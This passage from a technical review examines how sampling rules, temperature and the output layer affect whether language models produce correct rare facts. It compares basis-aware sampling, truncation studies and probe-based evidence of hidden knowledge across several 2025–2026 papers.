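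Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the softmax bottleneck causes some of the errors that truncation corrects, because it gives some impossible tokens too much probability. A threshold can't remove these tokens without also removing valid tokens that have less probability, but the output matrix W gives some information about which tokens might be affected.

### Basis-aware sampling

Their method, basis-aware sampling, uses the fact that the gradient for the hidden state is zero when that state is as good as it can be. Averaged over the words that can come next, this means

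Wᵀp_model = Wᵀp_true

Many distributions satisfy this equation, and the true one must be among them, so a token is valid if they all give it nonzero probability. The method also limits how far each true probability can exceed the model's, since otherwise too many distributions would qualify.

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a model of width 1 and three tokens, here called A, B and C. They assume that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the probability the model gives it.

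| Token | Row of W | Model's probability | Highest possible true probability | Could the true probability be zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 | yes |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.95 | no |
| C | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 | no |

The average of the three rows is about 0.585 under the model's probabilities, and it must be the same under the true distribution. A may be invalid, because giving B 0.70 and C 0.30 produces that average without it. B must have some probability, because the average could not exceed 0.55 without it. C must also have some, because A would otherwise need a probability of 0.78, which is above its limit. The method therefore keeps C, which has a model probability of 0.17, and rejects A, which has 0.33. Under the same assumption, an ordinary threshold would be 0.47 and keep only B.

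For a real vocabulary, checking a token requires solving a linear programme, which takes over a minute even with commercial software. Finlayson and colleagues cut this to about a second by using the 20 most important directions of W instead of all 700 to 1,200. This shortcut can reject tokens that the full check would accept, but not the reverse. Since the most probable tokens pass without a check, the average time is about 0.1 seconds per token, or 50 seconds for a reply of 500 tokens.

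They tested the method on four sizes of GPT-2, using 5,000 openings of web texts, and scored the continuations with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text. No method was best at every size. With strict settings, close to greedy decoding, adding the basis-aware check to eta sampling raised the score at all four sizes, by 1.8 to 2.8 points. At a strict setting, human judges preferred the new method in 48% of comparisons and ordinary eta sampling in 47%.

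MAUVE scores rose as the researchers used more directions of W, which supports their view that the bottleneck causes some of the errors. But the guarantee assumes that each hidden state is the best possible one for its context. Izzo's comparison with freely adjustable vectors suggests that the hidden states of trained models may be far from optimal.

Even if the guarantee held, a valid token might not begin a right answer. Finlayson and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of countries and capitals that ended just before the capital of Ghana. The model gave "Acc", the start of "Accra", a probability of 0.99. Top-p, epsilon and eta sampling kept only that token. The basis-aware method also kept "Ab", "Kum" and "Ghana", which each have a probability below 0.01 and don't begin the right answer. This method would help a model state an improbable fact only if a wrong token ranked first, and it would also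 keep other wrong tokens.

### Factual recall

On average, temperature has little effect on how often current models recall facts. Pan and colleagues tested four open models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The share of questions on which a model recalled both accounts differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between temperatures of 0 and 1, and no difference was statistically significant.

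Temperature can still affect individual questions. Moving from greedy decoding to ordinary sampling raises the chance of "Ankara" from zero to 3%, but on a question where the right answer has a probability of 0.62, it lowers the chance of giving that answer from 100% to 62%. These gains and losses can cancel out over a whole test. Pan and colleagues also kept all other settings fixed, so any top-p or top-k limit would still have removed the least probable tokens at a temperature of 1.

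*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, sometimes by more than 60% for small models. But it tested only questions that each model had answered correctly before, so it could not detect gains. For questions about a supplied document, which test reading more than recall, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that a temperature of zero gave the highest accuracy of four settings in 60% of 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, though the differences were mostly small.

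Drawing many answers makes a larger difference. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions without reasoning first. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and tested them on different facts. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.1% to 46.4%. The trained models often did as well with one or two draws as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially with 256 draws, so the original models could already produce many of the answers that the trained models got right, but only rarely.

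Training also corrected 6% to 13% of the errors where the right answer had not appeared in 128 draws from the original model. Yang and colleagues describe these facts as deeply suppressed. Sampling may have missed some of them by chance, since an answer with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 128 draws 28% of the time.

Reasoning can raise the chance of a right answer beyond what repeated direct answers achieve. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 answers from three models with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in every case, sometimes almost doubling it. Even repetitions of "Let me think." in place of the reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. The extra text gives the layers more computation before the answer, which can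 change the answer's probability in a way that no sampling rule can.

### Reasoning tasks

Truncation is less likely to remove a right answer when many different token sequences lead to it. A maths solution can begin with dozens of different tokens, but a short factual answer can begin with only a few.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (ICLR 2026) that stricter truncation often helps with reasoning. They compared models' token probabilities with reference solutions. When the top token in a small Qwen model had a probability above 0.8, it matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second most likely token matched 3.9% of the time. When the top token's probability was low, all candidates were usually wrong.

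The table shows their results on GSM8K for majority votes over 32 solutions at a temperature of 1.

| Truncation rule | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| Top-k | 41.9% | 73.9% | 81.0% |
| Top-p | 43.6% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Min-p | 46.6% | 76.6% | 81.2% |

Truncation helped the smallest model most and made almost no difference to the largest. Li and colleagues note that a later study, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), criticised the effectiveness of min-p.

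They also tested GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths with an ε of 0.05, which would remove "Ankara" as an answer to the question about Turkey. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 92.2% to 95.6% on the 2025 problems and fell from 93.3% to 92.6% on the 2024 ones. Each set has 30 problems, so the larger change is about one problem. Truncation did not noticeably reduce the model's chance of finding a solution, but this may not hold for factual recall.

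Temperature matters more when a model has many attempts. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, on maths, programming and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The chance of a right answer fell as the temperature rose if greedy decoding was right, but rose from zero to a single peak and then fell if greedy decoding was wrong. "Ankara" follows the second pattern, peaking at about 6% near a temperature of 1.8. *CarBoN* (2025) reports that the best temperature is higher for harder reasoning problems and for larger numbers of attempts.

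Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) argue in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* for mixing temperatures. Drawing 1,024 answers at each of 12 temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than drawing 1,024 at a single temperature, but the mixture had about 12 times as many attempts. In a fairer test with Qwen3-4B on the 2025 competition maths set, increasing the attempts at one temperature to 13,312 solved no more problems, while mixing temperatures solved about two more out of 30.

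Some of the differences between temperatures could be due to chance. In one example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 attempts would produce no solution about 13% of the time. Orly and colleagues found that mixing temperatures usually brings only a modest gain over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts.

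### More right answers and more wrong ones

A sampling rule uses only the probabilities, so it cannot keep "Ankara" on one question without keeping equally improbable wrong answers on others. To calculate this trade-off, suppose the model gives the same probabilities on many questions as it does on the one about Turkey. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so the top token is right on 62% of the questions, the second on 20%, and so on.

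| Rule | One draw is right | At least one of 1,000 draws is right |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 56.8% | 98.6% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 45.3% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary sampling | 43.5% | 99.1% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 31.8% | 99.7% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 produces a right answer on another 1.1% of questions, but it also raises the average number of wrong answers per 1,000 draws from 432 to 682. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 is better than a top-p of 0.95 on both measures, because it makes improbable answers rare without removing them. In long texts, the tokens that truncation removes could do more damage if they were sampled, so truncation might be the better choice.

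A majority vote can't pick out the extra right answers on the question about Turkey, because "Istanbul" is the most common answer at every setting in the table. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in practice when a vote over 32 direct answers was only marginally more accurate than greedy decoding.

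## How much of the gap between probes and stated answers can the output layer explain?

The output layer probably does little to explain why models never produce some answers that a probe ranks first. It may explain more of a second gap, in which a probe ranks answers better than the model's own judgements do when researchers show it each answer and ask whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues measured both gaps in *Inside-Out*, and later studies of yes-or-no questions and of reasoning help separate the possible causes.

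### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, they take every pair of a right answer a and a wrong answer a′. Given some method S of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs)

A K of 1 means the model has perfect knowledge of the answer under that scoring method. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than every score based on its token probabilities.

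They tried three scores based on token probabilities:

- P(a | q) is the probability of writing the answer after the question.
- The length-normalised version is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.
- P(True) is the probability that the model labels the answer as correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer.

The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and the answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, and no names from those questions appeared in the test.

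The test had about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, which are hard to guess because each has so many possible answers. The researchers drew 1,000 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had a larger model from another family grade them. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the answer listed in the dataset, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

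The probe had a higher average K than all three probability scores for every combination of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best probability score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma's scores ranked six candidate answers.

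| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. But even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5, so applying a threshold of 0.5 to each answer separately would reject all six.

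Neither spelling nor search can explain why Gemma answers "BMW". That answer has more than half the total probability, so greedy decoding and any wider search would return it. The two right answers have a combined probability of about 0.012, roughly one-sixtieth that of "BMW".

### Answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For some of these, the probe still ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate. For 7.2% of all questions, it did so even though the model gave that answer a probability below 0.01.

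Decoding can't have caused these failures. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so an early greedy choice could not have blocked the right answer. They also calculated the answer's low probability directly from the model, so that figure doesn't depend on how they sampled. Dividing the answer's probability among several spellings is also an unlikely cause, because the grader accepted any wording of the right answer. By the earlier rule for repeated draws, the combined probability of all the right wordings is probably below about 0.003.

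The researchers also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, which gave 12% more right answers than greedy decoding. When they added the dataset's answer to the candidates, the improvement rose to 52%. If greedy decoding answered 20 out of 100 questions correctly, a 12% improvement would bring the total to about 22, and a 52% improvement to about 30. More than three-quarters of the possible improvement therefore depended on answers that the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts.

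Luck is unlikely to explain the probe's success, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. However, the dataset's answer is always a real name, while some of the model's wrong answers may be invented. A probe that merely scored real names above invented ones would then rank the dataset's answer too high. To check for this, researchers could add a candidate that correctly answers a different question, such as another bus manufacturer, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

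### Judging an answer and producing one

The output layer is not the only difference between the probe and the model's own answer, because only the probe reads a state that includes a candidate answer. P(True) helps to separate the two differences, because it uses the output layer but also has the candidate in its input. If each term stands for the average K of one score, we can split the whole gap into two parts:

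probe − P(a | q) = [probe − P(True)] + [P(True) − P(a | q)]

Both scores in the second bracket come from the same output layer. P(True) did better than P(a | q) for every model and question type, so part of the gap disappears when the model only has to judge a supplied answer. For example, a model might associate "Volvo Buses" with the vehicles the company made, but fail to recall the company from "B58". Once "Volvo Buses" is in the input, the layers can use that association.

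This comparison doesn't fully rule out the output layer as a cause of the gap. To judge an answer, the model only has to write "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, so it avoids any difficulty the output layer might have with the tokens of a rare name.

In the first bracket, both scores use a state that includes the candidate. Gekhman and colleagues apply the softmax to the logits of "A" and "B" alone, which gives

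P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_A − w_B) · h))

The output layer's comparison of answers A and B has the same form as a linear probe, but its direction, w_A − w_B, comes from the unembedding. The trained probe can use a better direction and read an earlier layer. The probe's constant b makes no difference, because adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to matter much, since in early experiments a probe did about as well on the prompt asking for a judgement as on the one asking for an answer.

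The probe's 40% lead is over P(True), the best of the probability scores. This lead could be a readout loss, in which the final hidden state contains the information but the difference between two logits barely depends on it. The unembedding would still preserve that information, because the full set of logits nearly always determines the hidden state. The unembedding also doesn't prevent the layers from moving the state along w_A − w_B when an answer is right. If the probe's advantage comes from an earlier layer, the information may also have faded before it reached the output layer.

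Rounding might account for a little of the probe's lead. In the Volvo example, P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and K counts a tie as a failure. Near 0.98, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, and all the P(True) scores above 0.9 in the table match bfloat16 numbers. If Gemma ran in this format, "Volvo Buses" may have scored slightly higher than "BMW Group" before rounding.

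### Vocabulary size and width

If the rank limit caused the gap, we'd expect larger gaps in models with more vocabulary tokens per dimension of the hidden state. The table compares the three models.

| Model | Vocabulary size V | Width d | V divided by d | Probe's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 256,000 | 3,584 | 71 | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 | about 49% |

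Gemma fits the prediction, but Mistral does not. Mistral has the same width as Llama and about a quarter of the vocabulary, yet its gap is more than three times as large as Llama's.

Comparing three models gives only weak evidence, because they also differ in their training data and methods, and Gemma received a different prompt. The gaps also depend on how well each model judges answers. Llama's gap is small partly because its P(True) scores are good. The probe beat the other two probability scores by considerably more. A fairer test would be to train models that differ only in the output layer.

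### Gaps on yes-or-no questions

To answer a yes-or-no question, a model only has to give one of two common tokens a higher logit than the other. Any unembedding with different rows for the two tokens allows this. If a probe does better than the model's answers on these questions, neither the rank limit nor a rare spelling can explain the gap.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports such a gap on logic problems. Qwen3 models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model answered "YES" every time. The table compares the models' answers with two other scores by AUROC, which measures how well each score ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones.

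| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Suppose a model's logit difference, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", is about 4 for valid conclusions and 2 for invalid ones. The model answers "YES" to both because both numbers are positive, but a threshold of 3 would separate them. Similarly, Qwen3 0.6B's average logit difference was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but valid conclusions usually scored higher than invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.93 on other logical structures, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

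A bias on one token in the output layer would have the same effect as the new threshold. But worked examples in the prompt can also correct the offset, without any change to the output layer. With four examples, the average logit difference fell almost exactly to the normal threshold, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

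A constant offset cannot explain the 40% lead in *Inside-Out*, because it doesn't change how a score ranks the candidate answers to a question. The AUROCs are more relevant to that lead because they also measure ranking. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC for conclusions was only 0.008 higher than the logit difference's, so the direction w_YES − w_NO captured nearly everything the probe did. Judgements about obscure facts seem to differ, since probes had large leads in Gemma and Mistral models of a similar size, although the two studies used different measures.

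The probe also detected more than logical validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance. Some invalid conclusions were evidently implausible on their own.

There is also reason for caution about tests in which models write their own answers. When the models wrote conclusions to the logic problems, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise. Such features would probably be less useful for ranking short names, but confirming this would require applying the same check to the answers in *Inside-Out*.

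### A less convincing yes-or-no gap

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a larger gap on questions about cause and effect. They used 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was at least 96.9%, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

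Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label their probe learned is partly confounded with the format of the question. They trained the probe on pairs of questions with cause and effect in opposite orders, so it may have detected the order rather than which answer the premises supported. On a better-controlled set of questions, Qwen2.5 14B's probe and its written answers were both right every time, so there was no gap to explain.

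The models' answers also don't clearly revert to common sense, although the paper suggests they do. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 50.0% of the questions that contradict common sense and 53.7% of those that agree with it.

When Qwen2.5 7B had to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B, it was almost always right. But the correct option was always A, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the score. The model doesn't have this preference on every question, because it usually chose B when A and B stood for yes and no.

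Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong and replaced the hidden state after the last layer with one from a question it got right. The model then gave the right answer to 24 of the 42, compared with 13 for randomly chosen replacements. But the output layer receives only that state, so the model gives the answer to the other question. The experiment therefore can't show that the model represented the answer to the original one.

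### Recall through the same output layer

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recall facts that they have evidently stored. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test for storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to the name, and the model either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model supplied the name in more than half of eight attempts at either task.

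A fact counted as known only if the model passed the same test on four questions without the passage. Two asked for the missing name, here the club, and two reverse questions asked for the band.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning, but only 11% to 12% with it. Models built for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not stored.

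The unembedding is the same with and without reasoning, so it does not make these recovered answers impossible to write. The passage test also supports this, because a model that usually writes "Boardwalk" after the passage can rank each token of that answer first. If the model fails when the question appears alone, the cause must be a different hidden state. This argument doesn't cover reverse questions, because the band's name is already in the passage.

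Reverse questions show the same difference between judging and producing an answer as P(True). GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions, which asked for the missing name, and 74.0% on reverse questions. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but can't always retrieve the name. But the options may have made reverse questions easier in other ways, for example by letting the model rule out wrong answers.

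Gemini 3 Pro also had more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Reasoning improved recall more for the rare facts.

These figures may overstate the recall problem, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, with or without the passage. It would count as having stored 84% of facts but as knowing only 12%. Greedy decoding would answer every question correctly, so these failures would come from random sampling. Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold for other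 thresholds. Still, they observed that reasoning makes right answers more consistent, which could be part of why it helps.

An experiment in *Thinking to Recall* makes it clearer that the layers' computation matters. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 questions of the same four kinds as in *Inside-Out*. Repetitions of "Let me think." in place of reasoning raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%, and they also helped on the other set of questions mentioned earlier. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the improvement came partly from the extra computation and not only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

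Real reasoning helped more than the repeated phrase. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt. When the model could make several attempts at each question, adding these facts with reasoning switched off produced most of the improvement that reasoning had. The facts seem to have helped it retrieve the answer.

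The output layer could still contribute to the gap. The right answer has to outscore every competing token, and a question alone may produce a state that only weakly favours it. Reasoning could make the state favour the answer strongly enough for it to score highest, but with a different unembedding, the weaker state might have been sufficient.

### What each mechanism could explain

The table gives a rough limit for each output-side mechanism. Some limits are shares of wrong answers, while others refer to the probe's lead or to a particular experiment, so they can't be added. The 7.2% is the share of questions in *Inside-Out* where the probe's top-ranked answer never appeared in 1,000 samples.

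| Mechanism | How much it could explain | Evidence for this limit | Best case for a larger role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank limit | Almost nothing when there is one right answer | Two dimensions are enough to rank any token first, and Mistral has a large gap despite its small vocabulary | The rows of related names can force their probabilities to rise together |
| Tokens that can never rank first | Almost nothing | Exact tests found none in nine language models | There appears to be no published exact test of a recent model |
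| Weaker training signal | Unknown | No published study compares probes and answers at different output ranks | A model with an output rank of 32 learned about 16 times more slowly than one with full rank |
| Poor readout | At most the 40% lead over P(True), plus an unknown part of the gap in producing names | On logic problems, the logit difference was almost as good as a probe in larger models | The probe beats P(True) although both have the candidate answer in their input |
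| Offset between "YES" and "NO" | 31 percentage points of accuracy in a 0.6B model, but none at 4B | A constant offset can't change the ranking of answers to one question | Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, larger offsets went with lower accuracy |
| Split spellings | Up to about 1% of wrong answers in the largest tuned Qwen model and 4% in the largest Llama, and probably none of the 7.2% | One token usually has nearly all of the right answer's first-token mass | Base models split their probability more |
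| Token boundaries | Almost nothing in ordinary English chat | Prompts without a trailing space normally end at a boundary | A misplaced space can make a familiar word almost impossible |
| Search errors | Probably few wrong answers, and none of the 7.2% | A search over first characters barely improved accuracy | Several wrong names can share a first token that beats the right one |
| Truncated sampling | None of the 7.2%, but potentially any answer with a low-ranked first token | The model itself gave the missing answers a low probability | Common settings can remove a right answer with a 3% probability |

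The strongest argument that the output layer explains part of the gap is that the unembedding has to work for every kind of text, so its rows can't all point in the best direction for judging or recalling facts. A probe trained on a few thousand answers finds a better direction for judging. Fitting a single number corrected nearly a third of the smallest Qwen model's answers to the logic problems. Similar weaknesses might affect how models write names, where the right token has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, not just one alternative.

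But the probe in *Inside-Out* can't tell us whether this happens, because it reads a state that already includes the answer. Researchers would need to score candidates using the state before the answer begins. They could compute one vector, h(q), from the question alone and another, e(a), from the candidate's name alone, and train a matrix M to combine them:

score(q, a) = h(q)ᵀ M e(a)

They would have to train M on questions about other people and products, so that it couldn't learn the tested facts itself. If this score ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", the state from which Gemma starts its answer would contain evidence that the token scores don't reflect. If it didn't, while the ordinary probe still did, the probe's success would more likely come from the supplied answer.
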